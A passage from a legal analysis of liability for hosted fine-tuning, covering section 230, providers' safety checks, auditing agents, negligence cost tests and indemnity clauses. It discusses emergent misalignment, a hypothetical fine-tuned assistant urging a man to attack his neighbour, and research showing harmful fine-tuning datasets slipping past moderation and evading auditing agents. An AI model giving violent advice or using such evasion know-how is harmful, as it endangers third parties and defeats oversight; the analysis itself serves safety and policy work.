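No customer in *Garcia* had retrained a hosted model. The closest comparison in the order is the app's custom characters, which users create by entering a name and description. Garcia alleged that these characters still relied mainly on the startup's programming and training data. Fine-tuning gives a customer more influence over the model, because the customer's data changes its weights.

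The table compares what Garcia alleged about Google with the position of a provider that runs a self-service platform.

| Fact | Google, as alleged | Self-service provider | Better for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | First built at Google, then developed by the startup | Provider supplies the base model and stores the fine-tuned one | Neighbour |
| Technology | Contributed intellectual property and AI technology | Supplies the training method and default settings | Neighbour |
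| Computing | Supplied processors the startup needed | Runs the training and generates every answer | Neighbour |
| Tailoring | Fitted its services to the startup's needs | Offers standard tools to all customers | Provider |
| Business ties | Convertible note, later a $2.7 billion deal | Ordinary fees | Provider |
| Knowledge | Internal reports on LaMDA's dangers | Research on fine-tuning, and any test results for this model | Depends on the tests |
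| Source of the defect | Humanlike manner of the model itself | Customer's data acting on the model | Provider |

A provider is closer to the finished product than Google allegedly was. If renting out processors can count as taking part in integration, training the model and serving its answers should too. Under Conway's reasoning, the neighbour could probably survive a motion to dismiss, but a court that follows the Restatement's commentary more closely might dismiss the component claim.

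The provider can best distinguish its case from Garcia by pointing to the source of the defect. Garcia alleged that Google knew its model was dangerous before the startup launched anything, whereas a provider's base model may be safe until a customer's data changes it. This argument is much weaker if the court treats the fine-tuned model as the component.

The neighbour's negligence claim does not depend on section 5. Under Florida law, a defendant owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and it is in a position to control that risk. Conway held that the defendants met this test by releasing the app, but did not examine Google's control separately. A provider that can test, filter or withdraw a model meets the test more clearly than Google did.

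### Section 230

Under section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the post's author but not Meta. The *Garcia* order does not mention section 230, but a fine-tuning provider would raise it as a defense because the customer supplied the training data.

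But the firm supplied code, whereas the provider's model generated the advice. Section 230 treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of that information, so the company behind a chatbot has trouble arguing that the output is someone else's. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, agrees that it does not protect AI companies from liability for what their chatbots say.

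AI companies could argue that a chatbot only remixes its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail when the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. The neighbour can make the same argument, because none of the firm's 6,000 examples mentions violence. With emergent misalignment, therefore, the less the harmful advice resembles the customer's data, the easier it is for the provider to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but the harder it is to argue under section 230 that the advice was the customer's information. A provider would have a better section 230 defence if a customer trained a model on defamatory articles and the model repeated them.

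According to Reason, Goldman has suggested that the law might treat a model and the person prompting it as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. That would probably not protect the provider, since a co-creator is partly responsible for the content. In *Bouck*, a case about social media advertising, a court has already let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the ruling is preliminary and binds no other court.

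The neighbour can also try to avoid section 230 by suing over the design of the fine-tuning service instead of the publication of the advice. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), finds that claims about an AI system's design are more likely to survive early dismissal than claims about third-party content. Courts disagree about algorithms that recommend other people's posts. A federal appeals court let some claims over TikTok's algorithm continue in 2024, while a New York appeals court held in 2025 that section 230 protects such algorithms. The New York decision gives a provider only limited help, because a fine-tuned model writes its own sentences instead of recommending other people's posts.

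The defence has also become less useful for ending a case early. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington, dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against rulings that denied it section 230 protection. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, say the ruling turns an immunity from being sued into a mere defence against liability, and object that quick dismissals were the law's main benefit. If a federal trial judge in those states rejects a provider's section 230 defence, the provider will usually have to go through evidence-gathering before it can appeal. The neighbour could then demand the training data, the safety-test results and any surviving copy of the model.

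## The checks Microsoft and OpenAI run, and whether the law should require them

A negligence claim by the neighbour depends largely on what the provider checked and what a better check would have found. Microsoft and OpenAI check customers' fine-tuning jobs, but they seem to check mainly for openly harmful data and for models that produce harmful content when someone tries to get it. Emergent misalignment can get past both kinds of check. Researchers have built better checks, but these cost money, and any check will stop some harmless jobs.

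### What the two companies check

Microsoft has checked fine-tuning jobs at two stages since May 2024. In *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, a post on a Microsoft blog, AliciaFrame (2024) explains that customers worried about removing a model's safeguards by accident, and that Microsoft also wanted to stop deliberate abuse. The neighbour's lawyers could cite this post because it shows that Microsoft knew, nine months before the first paper on emergent misalignment, that a customer could unintentionally damage a model's safety training.

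Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and if a job fails, it tells the customer which category caused the problem. After training, it uses simulated conversations to test the model for the same four kinds of content. Microsoft does not charge for a run that fails at either stage, so a customer loses time to a false alarm but pays no training fee.

OpenAI also scans the file before training. When it rejects a file, it tells the customer that the file contains "too many examples" that violate its policies or is an attempt to produce outputs that would, according to messages several customers have posted online. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, according to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. These include violence, threatening harassment, instructions for illegal acts, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Advice to attack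 a neighbour could fall under any of those four. The guide does not give the test questions or the pass marks, so an outsider cannot tell whether the tests would prompt the model to give such advice.

A job log that a customer posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows part of the process. Training took 47 minutes, and then OpenAI's system began evaluating the model against its usage policies. One test was named "refusals_v3", which suggests that it measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The job failed because that test kept crashing.

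Google and Amazon describe less checking before deployment. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation that the customer sets up, with sample code that scores the model for fluency. The guide mentions no scan of the data for harmful content and no safety test of the tuned model, though Google may run checks it does not describe. Google also filters a model's answers during use. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers cannot turn off the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. The filters for harassment and dangerous content are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, so the software firm would have to turn them on.

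Amazon's documented checks also run during use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for their inputs and outputs, and says Amazon may run automated abuse detection. For customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes software that checks questions and answers for harmful content, including incitement to violence. Amazon can then ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access. This comes closest to monitoring the conversation that led to the neighbour's injury, but it might reveal a pattern only after the first person has been hurt.

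Anthropic has relied at least partly on prevention. It states in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its fine-tuning technique preserves the original models' low risk of harmful outputs.

### Complaints about false alarms

Customers on OpenAI's developer forum complain that its checks block harmless work:

- In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged almost nothing. OpenAI rejected the file anyway.
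- In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 and blocked it for newer models.
- In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer had to cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before it went through.
- In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer trained a model on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings, and this time the model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

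Microsoft's customers have similar problems. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a classifier that needed violent examples in its training data. Ayala's organisation already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the training job still failed.

These complaints are weak evidence. Nobody else has examined the files, and customers whose jobs went smoothly have no reason to post, so the complaints don't show how often the checks raise false alarms. Some of the rejections may have been correct, since a dataset can be harmful as a whole even when every line looks fine, and the public moderation tool checks only one piece of text at a time.

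The report about the identical dataset is more persuasive, because the customer's comparison used the same data throughout and the reply reads like an admission that something had gone wrong. It suggests that OpenAI's test, or the training, gave inconsistent results at least once. If a model like the firm's had passed that test, the neighbour could use the thread to question how reliable the pass was.

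### Why the checks can miss emergent misalignment

Suppose one of the firm's 6,000 examples asks for a function that saves a file, and the reply leaves out a security step. A scan for violence, sex, hate and self-harm would correctly find none, and a human reviewer might see only a beginner's mistake. A tool that judges each example separately cannot detect the danger, which comes from thousands of such replies together and partly from what the users requested. In the experiments, the same code did far less harm when users had asked for flawed examples.

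Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They ran OpenAI's moderation tool on eight datasets that earlier research had shown to produce harmful models, including the insecure code. The tool flagged nothing in most of them, and in one of the others it flagged only harmless examples. The researchers then trained the models through OpenAI's service and report that they got past its existing defences. The neighbour could cite this as evidence that a provider should have known by 2025 that its checks did not stop this kind of model.

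Refusal tests fail for a different reason. They measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a model trained on insecure code usually still refuses them. A better test would check whether the model gives harmful answers to open-ended questions.

Such a test need not be large. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer in 50 is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.4% are misaligned, the chance falls to about 18%, and the tester needs roughly 750 answers to reach 95%. Dubiński and colleagues' model with this lower rate gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when it had to use a code template, so 50 questions in that template would almost certainly have exposed the problem. A provider can therefore learn much more from the same number of questions by testing a model with the customer's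 own instructions and answer format.

Scoring the answers is difficult. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that results depend on which model acts as judge and where the researchers set the threshold, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. Two models with the same score on Betley and colleagues' eight questions can also misbehave in different ways. A law that only required providers to test for emergent misalignment would let them choose a lenient judge model.

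Providers can also check a fine-tuned model's internal activity. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an audit that runs standard prompts through the model, measures a pattern in that activity, and compares the result with models already known to be clean or misaligned. According to the paper, the audit is ready for use in testing fine-tuned models. Its error estimates apply only to training similar to the paper's insecure-code experiments, so it might work well on the firm's model but poorly on one trained on bad medical advice.

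### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues built their own check, an AI agent that investigates a fine-tuning job before deployment. It can read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests, in any order. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on the eight harmful models and five benign ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. They report that, with all the tools, the agent caught the harmful models in about 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and raised a false alarm in one of the 100 audits of benign models (1%). It caught each harmful model at least once.

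The agent did much better when it could combine the data with tests of the model:

| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after training | 1.4% |
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Every tool, including tests adapted to the training data | 56.2% |

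These figures are imprecise because the study ran only 100 audits of benign models, so one score can decide the result at a 1% false-positive rate. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run code, its detection rate at that level was only 4.2%, probably because a few benign models scored high and raised the threshold. The five benign datasets were also deliberately difficult, so the study cannot show how often the agent would wrongly flag an ordinary customer.

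Some of the false alarms were arguably justified. One of the supposedly benign models was trained on insecure code written for teaching, and Dubiński and colleagues later found traces of misalignment in models trained on that data. Another, trained on a language with few available texts, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The agent may have found real damage that the customer never intended, which a provider would want to know about in the version of the case where the firm is unaware.

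A simple audit, in which an agent could only read the training data and question the models, cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 20.3% of harmful jobs. When another agent reviewed the results of ten such audits, the detection rate rose to 49.4%, with no false alarms in the test. The researchers conclude that the agent needs more work before companies rely on it, since attackers could still often evade it. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably do better.

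### The tugboats without radios

Courts judge carelessness partly by what others in the industry do, but an industry cannot set its own standard. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

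A fine-tuning provider that runs no check before deployment can't rely much on industry custom as a defence, because Microsoft and OpenAI have shown that checks are practical. Those two companies have a stronger defence because they can tell a jury that they do more than some competitors, and common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care. But if their checks look for the wrong thing, the neighbour can argue that they were still careless, like a tug owner who supplied a compass but no radio.

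The comparison is imperfect because radio receivers in 1928 were cheap and reliable enough to receive a forecast, whereas the best auditing agent in the 2025 study missed more than 40% of harmful fine-tuning jobs. Egler and colleagues published their agent's code, so a provider could at least have tried it. If an injury happened in late 2025, a court would probably accept that the provider had needed more time to try it. By late 2026, a provider would find it harder to explain why it had neither tried such a tool nor added open-ended questions to its tests.

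### Working out whether a check is worth its cost

Under Hand's later test from *Carroll Towing*, a court weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. An invented example shows how much the result depends on false alarms.

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, and one job in 200,000 leads to a harm of $5 million. The expected harm is $2.5 million a year. A check that costs $5 per job costs $500,000 a year. If the check halves the risk, it prevents $1.25 million in expected harm a year, so a provider that skips it is careless.

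Now suppose the check wrongly blocks 1% of jobs, and each mistake costs the customer $1,000 in delay and lost work. That raises the burden by $1 million, to $1.5 million, so skipping the check is now reasonable. The provider doesn't pay the extra $1 million, but a court can count it because the burden of a precaution includes what other people lose by it.

The table adds three variations. In the third row, a person reviews each flagged job for $100 and releases the harmless ones without delay. The last two rows use detection rates from the auditing-agent study and assume that catching a harmful job prevents the harm. The ten-audit version costs an estimated $11 per job.

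| Check | Cost of running it | Cost of false alarms | Harm prevented | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 check with no false alarms | $500,000 | None | $1.25 million | Yes |
| $5 check that wrongly blocks 1% | $500,000 | $1 million | $1.25 million | No |
| $5 check with human review | $500,000 | $100,000 | $1.25 million | Yes |
| Simple $1 audit | $100,000 | $1 million | $508,000 | No |
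| Ten audits and a final review | $1.1 million | None | $1.24 million | Yes, barely |

Small changes in the assumptions reverse these answers. In the second row, the check becomes worthwhile if the false-alarm rate falls below 0.75%, or if one job in about 167,000 causes the harm instead of one in 200,000. Nobody knows the real rate of harm that precisely. The jury would also hear the case after a man had been beaten, when it is easy to overestimate how likely the beating was.

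The example is more useful for designing a check than for deciding a case. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the $5 check blocks 4,000 harmless jobs for every injury it prevents, so a provider should look more closely at a flagged job before rejecting it. A quick appeal to a human reviewer may matter more than a better detector. The customers on OpenAI's forum seem to have had trouble even finding out what was wrong with their files.

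A provider can also reduce the danger without blocking anyone. Under Hand's test, the lower learning rate that Schreiber and Goldstein tried may be the neighbour's easiest precaution to defend, because it reduced the skill they were training so little. The provider would answer that one result with GPT-4o does not justify slower learning for every customer, some of whom would have to pay for more training. But providers already encourage customers to leave this setting alone. Google Cloud recommends starting with its default values, which it chose for output quality. A provider whose default favours quality over safety should at least know how much that choice reduces safety.

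### Screening, evaluation, both or neither

A legislature could settle part of this by requiring checks. In most American states, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness, or at least as evidence of it, if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the provider had skipped a required test, the neighbour would not need to argue about Hand's formula. Obeying the law would help the provider's case but would seldom be a complete defence.

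Dataset screening costs little and lets a provider warn an innocent customer before anyone has built a harmful model. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI describes a scan for security flaws among its checks. Such a scan would have revealed to the unaware firm that its supplier had sold it bad code, and would have caught the flaws that the careless firm should have looked for itself. But it would also flag harmless datasets from customers who train models to find security flaws, and a malicious firm could keep changing its data until the data passed.

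Post-training evaluation has the advantage of measuring the model's behaviour, whatever caused it. The harm to other people is the same whether the training data was flawed by accident or on purpose. A basic evaluation also doesn't require the provider to read the customer's data, which matters if that data consists of medical records or legal files. The weakness of evaluation is that a model can behave well in the test and badly in the product.

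Egler and colleagues' results support checking both the training data and the finished model, since their agent did best when it used the data to decide what to ask the model. This suggests a modest form of mandatory screening, in which the data guides the tests but suspicious-looking data alone does not block a job. Customers like Ayala, who need violent examples to build a classifier, could then go ahead if the finished model behaved well.

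There are also serious arguments for requiring neither, including privacy. Many customers would dislike an AI agent reading their files, even if no person saw them. Microsoft tries to limit the intrusion by running its evaluations in private workspaces and keeping only the verdict. Providers do make exceptions to customer privacy when they think the risk is high enough. For example, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days to detect abuse, although some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026.

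Cost is a weaker objection for large providers, since even ten audits would add less than 10% to the price of a $120 job. It matters more for a small company that hosts open-weight models and has no safety staff. False alarms would hurt small customers most. A large customer can usually get help from an account manager, but the person who cut 120 examples to 15 had to write a script and guess.

A detailed law could also go out of date. If legislators had required refusal tests in 2023, when weakened refusals were the known danger, providers could have complied and still missed emergent misalignment. A duty to run tests that reflect current research would last longer, but it would bring back some of the uncertainty that a statute is meant to remove.

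### The fear that checking creates liability

A provider's lawyers may advise it to check less, because a failed test gives the provider the specific knowledge that a negligent entrustment claim requires. Evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove carelessness, but they do not protect the results of tests the provider ran beforehand.

Offering a check can also create a duty to run it carefully. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), someone who takes on a service that is necessary to protect third parties may be liable for doing it carelessly if, for example, another person relied on it. A customer might say that it skipped its own tests because its model had already passed the provider's check. OpenAI's advice that customers run their own evaluations partly protects it against that argument.

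Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats this as a general weakness of relying on lawsuits. Society depends on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, but the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing those risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts ensuring that developers look for and reduce risks.

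The fear is understandable but overdone for fine-tuning providers. Researchers have published the general danger, so a provider that avoids testing can still be found liable because it should have known. Ignorance helps only against claims that require actual knowledge. A legal requirement to test would remove that advantage, since every provider would have results. Lawmakers could also limit how claimants may use the results of a required test, but that would make it harder for people like the neighbour to prove their case.

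### Letting a jury infer carelessness

Even with good evidence rules, the neighbour may struggle to show what the provider did wrong. Product liability law has a doctrine for a similar problem. If a new car's steering suddenly fails, the driver can sometimes get the case to a jury without identifying the faulty part, because steering does not normally fail without a defect.

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Urging a man to attack someone closely resembles the crime of solicitation, so the rule would probably cover the neighbour's claim. He would still have to convince the jury that the developer was careless and that the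 assistant's advice led to the attack.

The rule suits a developer's own chatbot better than a fine-tuned model. In product cases, the claimant usually has to rule out other likely causes, such as a later alteration, and here the customer's data is an obvious one. The provider would argue that the assistant's behaviour is as much evidence of the customer's carelessness as of the provider's. But the provider holds the test results and the settings, and often the only means of comparing the model with the original. It seems fair to let the jury hear the case and have the provider explain what it checked. A provider with good records could do so easily, so the rule would also give providers a reason to test.

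The inference is much weaker in the malicious version, because the firm's intention explains the harm without any mistake by the provider. It is strongest in the unaware version, where a respectable customer uploaded ordinary-looking code, the provider approved the model, and nobody else, except perhaps the data supplier, seems to have done anything wrong.

### Duties for providers and customers

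Zhang would extend the duty of care across the whole fine-tuning process, so passing one test before deployment would not end it. In the running example, this could require the firm to check its supplier's code, the provider to choose safe settings and test the result, and both to respond to complaints. Zhang also proposes separate liability rules for data and an objective standard of foreseeability for new capabilities. Under that standard, the unaware firm could not defend itself merely by saying it had never heard of emergent misalignment. This could be hard on small businesses unless providers warn them.

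Zhang's proposed duty to keep records would solve a problem for claimants, but it conflicts with how Microsoft protects privacy. Microsoft's service keeps only the verdict, so it cannot show what it asked the model. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the test questions, the answers and the settings, but not the training data. Those records contain most of what the neighbour needs, though the answers might occasionally repeat something confidential that the model learned.

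In a paper that concentrates on the EU and the UK, Williams and colleagues compare three options for lawmakers. They call the company that develops a model "upstream" and anyone who modifies it "downstream".

The first option is to regulate downstream developers directly, such as by making them test modified models and report incidents. These developers know what their product is for, but there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and some lack the information to find the risks they create. The software firm, for example, could scan its code and try its assistant on ordinary conversation, but it could not examine the model's internal activity.

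The second option is to require upstream developers to reduce the risks of modification, including by limiting which changes customers can make. Williams and colleagues worry that this could make developers too restrictive, and they point out that no developer can predict every modification. The second objection is much weaker for a hosted service, because the provider can examine the data and the finished model. But if the provider hosts another company's model, a rule that covers only the original developer would leave out the company best able to test the result.

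The third option is to clarify how tort law applies, or publish voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. This would burden small companies least, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. A jury could still use the guidance as evidence of what a careful provider does, much as it uses industry custom.

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers, and including some duties about modification in any regulation of upstream developers. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers only if those developers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. That order makes sense for hosted fine-tuning because a few providers can test every job, whereas thousands of customers would each have to learn to do so. The exception is a customer on a service such as Microsoft's Programmed Training, who has taken over part of the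 provider's work.

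## What providers' contracts say about customers' fine-tuned models

A customer must accept the provider's standard terms before uploading any training data. These terms put most of the cost of a harmful model on the customer, mainly through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the provider's losses if a third party sues it. But someone harmed by the model can still sue the provider, because that person never agreed to the terms. The indemnity then protects the provider only if the customer can pay.

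### What the customer agrees to

OpenAI's main contract with businesses is its Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI rewrote the agreement in May 2025 and replaced that version on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas reports that the new version keeps mandatory arbitration, the exclusion of indirect damages and the liability cap of one year's fees. The May 2025 version still matters because OpenAI agreed that updates would not apply to disputes that had already arisen. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products.

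Amazon Bedrock customers accept two documents. The Customer Agreement of 1 June (AWS, 2026) sets the general rules for AWS's cloud, and the Service Terms of 11 May (AWS, 2026) add rules for AI. AWS revises the Service Terms often, and ConductAtlas recorded a newer version dated 13 October. Customers accept each change by continuing to use the service.

| Subject | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer is responsible for its input and promises that it has the rights to it | Same, for all the customer's content |
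| Fine-tuned model | Customer may use the service but owns no part of it | Customer has exclusive use but may not extract the weights |
| Banned uses | Breaking the law, OpenAI's policies or other people's rights, or bypassing safety measures | Breaking the law or AWS's policies |
| Inspection | OpenAI may use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse | AWS may ask for information about content and scan for abuse |
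| Suspension | For a breach, a legal requirement or a credible risk of harm | For a material breach, or if the use could expose anyone to liability |
| Warranty | Service will match its documentation, otherwise "as is" | None |
| Cap on liability | Previous 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Previous 12 months' fees for the service involved, except for indemnities |
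| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to the customer's application, inputs, outputs or breach | Claims about use of the service by the customer or its users, or about a breach |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Fine-tuning exception to the provider's output indemnity | Customer had no right to use the training files | Infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning |

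The neighbour's suit would fall within both OpenAI's and AWS's indemnities. OpenAI would treat the assistant as a "Customer Application", and AWS would treat the attacker's conversation as use by one of the firm's users. Neither indemnity depends on the customer's fault, so under the contract terms an unaware firm owes as much as a malicious one. The liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so the amount the firm could owe is unlimited, whereas the provider can usually limit what it owes the firm to a year's fees.

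Google Cloud's terms require the customer to defend Google against suits over the customer's data or applications, and allow Google to suspend a customer that does not fix a breach of Google's use policy within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas.

The companies differ more over who owns the fine-tuned model. According to ConductAtlas' *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention*, OpenAI promises each customer exclusive use of the models that customer fine-tunes. AWS makes the same promise, while Together AI gives customers ownership. Exclusive use without ownership looks a lot like a lease, which could help the neighbour in Florida, where strict liability covers leased products.

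### Providers cover copyright, not injuries

Providers also promise to protect their customers, but only against intellectual property claims. Google Cloud lists Gemini models on Vertex AI among the services its AI indemnities cover, and in 2023 Microsoft extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to the OpenAI models it hosts. Under such a promise, the provider may have to defend the software firm if a novelist sues because the assistant reproduced her book, but the firm must defend itself if the neighbour sues because the assistant had him beaten.

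A customer who fine-tunes a model can lose even this protection. AWS will not pay if "you have fine-tuned" the model and the infringement would not have happened otherwise. Applying that exception requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, which is also how the neighbour would prove causation. OpenAI's older contract, the *Business Terms*, excluded claims arising from fine-tuning "by any party other than us". The May 2025 agreement instead excludes claims arising from modification by anyone other than OpenAI, and does not mention fine-tuning.

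A provider could cite such wording in court to show that both sides regarded the customer as the one who changed the model. This is weak evidence, because the fine-tuning still ran on the provider's computers. A judge deciding what the provider owes someone outside the contract would look at what happened rather than how the contract describes it.

### The neighbour keeps his claims

The firm and OpenAI have agreed to arbitrate their disputes, but the neighbour can still sue either company in court and ask for a jury. The liability cap does not reduce his damages, and neither does the statement that OpenAI provides its services "as is". That statement disclaims only promises to the customer, so it does not remove the duty of care that tort law imposes towards other people.

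A person harmed by a customer's fine-tuned model can't bring a claim under OpenAI's agreement, because it rules out rights for third parties. For example, they couldn't sue for breach of contract if OpenAI failed to enforce its usage policies. They could still show the agreement to a jury as evidence of what OpenAI was able to do.

Arbitration can also split the case, so that a jury decides what the neighbour receives and an arbitrator later decides in private how much of that each company pays. The two could disagree about who was more to blame, unless the parties accept the jury's percentages of fault.

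If the neighbour sues only the firm and subpoenas AWS for its records, AWS can also charge the firm for AWS's legal fees and the hours its staff spend on the request.

### Who pays a $2 million judgment

Suppose the neighbour wins $2 million in the careless version, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the firm and 30% to the provider. For simplicity, this example ignores the attacker's share and the lawyers' fees.

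Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole $2 million from the provider. The provider can then seek contribution of $1.4 million from the firm, and it needs no contract to do so. California has much the same rule, called comparative indemnity. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager injured in a motorcycle race sued the organisers, and the California Supreme Court let one of them seek a share of the damages from the teenager's parents.

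An indemnity clause replaces the jury's percentages with the parties' own arrangement. If it covers everything, the firm must repay all $2 million.

| Situation | Firm pays | Provider pays | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity clause, both solvent | $1.4 million | $600,000 | $2 million |
| Full customer indemnity, both solvent | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| Firm has no money, joint and several liability | Nothing | $2 million | $2 million |
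| Firm has no money, several liability | Nothing | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Firm has no money, California's mixed rule | Nothing | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |

In the last row, half the damages ($1 million) are assumed to be for economic losses, so the provider owes all of that half but only 30% of the rest.

The indemnity raises the provider's claim against the firm from $1.4 million to $2 million, but this makes no difference if the firm has no money. If the neighbour collects everything from the provider and the firm has no other creditors, the provider can recover up to $1.4 million through contribution alone. The indemnity therefore helps only if the firm has more than $1.4 million, and it adds at most $600,000.

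The result changes slightly if the firm has other creditors. Suppose it goes bankrupt with $500,000 in assets and $1 million in other unsecured debts, and the creditors share the assets in proportion to their claims. The provider would recover about $292,000 on a contribution claim of $1.4 million and about $333,000 on an indemnity claim of $2 million. The indemnity clause shifts the entire loss to the firm on paper, but in this case it saves the provider only a little over $41,000.

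An indemnity from a small customer is worth only what the customer's insurance will pay. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not require customers to carry insurance, and a customer's policy may exclude AI-related claims or liability it accepted by contract. A malicious customer most clearly owes the indemnity but is the least likely to pay it, because California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful acts.

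The indemnity clause is more useful to the provider if the firm settles early. In California, a defendant that settles in good faith is generally protected from contribution claims by the other defendants, but not from claims under an indemnity it agreed to in writing. Without the clause, the firm could settle for a small sum and leave the provider to pay much of the remaining damages.

A provider that relies fully on these indemnities saves little by testing a rich customer's model, because that customer will reimburse it. A poor customer's mistakes could cost it the whole judgment, so a provider concerned only with its own costs would check poor customers' models most carefully. Some proposed American laws would make such indemnity clauses unenforceable.

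### Whether the indemnity covers the provider's own carelessness

The second row of the table is based on the assumption that the firm must pay for the provider's mistakes as well as its own. Courts are reluctant to read an indemnity that way unless the wording is clear. OpenAI's indemnity clause does not mention OpenAI's own negligence. California law governs OpenAI's agreement with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

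In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), a case about a collapsed trench, the California Supreme Court explained how to interpret such a clause. The clause may cover passive negligence, such as failing to discover a danger, but it usually does not cover active negligence, such as acting carelessly or knowingly letting a danger continue. The court treated this distinction as a guide to what the parties intended, not a rigid rule.

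A provider whose tests missed the problem would argue that it was passive. The firm would answer that the provider ran the training and chose the default learning rate, which sounds active. If the provider had seen a failed test and deployed the model anyway, the firm's argument would be much stronger than the provider's. The provider would then have to rely on contribution and would pay $600,000, the same amount it would pay without the clause.

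AWS's clause is broader because it covers any claim about use of the service, but it applies only as far as the law permits. AWS added that limit in September 2025.

Both companies' terms also let whoever pays the indemnity control the defence. A provider that insists on its indemnity may therefore have to let its case be run by a firm whose best argument against paying is that the provider was careless. A large provider might prefer to pay for its own lawyers and argue about reimbursement later, but under AWS's terms it could lose the indemnity by refusing to give up control.

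The cap matters most if the neighbour collects from the firm first. Without a valid indemnity, the firm could normally seek $600,000 from the provider. But if the firm spent only $3,000 on the service that year, the provider would argue that the cap limits its payment to that amount. The firm would respond that OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under the Agreement", whereas its right to contribution comes from the general law. That is a reasonable reading, and the cap would also not apply if the provider had been grossly negligent.

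The firm could also argue that the cap is too unfair to enforce. Businesses seldom win this argument, but a farming company did in *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982). It had bought a tomato-sorting machine that did not do the job, and a California appeals court refused to enforce terms on the seller's form that disclaimed warranties and excluded consequential damages. A small firm that clicked "I agree" had no more chance to bargain than the farming company did.

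OpenAI's one warranty is that its services will match their documentation, which describes a safety test in 13 categories. If OpenAI had skipped the test, the firm could also sue for breach of contract, though the cap would probably limit the damages.

### The right to inspect as evidence of control

A provider's contract weakens the component supplier's usual argument that it cannot see or influence the finished product. OpenAI's contract lets it use a customer's content to prevent abuse and suspend the service, without notice if necessary, to stop a "credible risk of harm" to a third party. AWS's contract lets it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use could expose a third party to liability.

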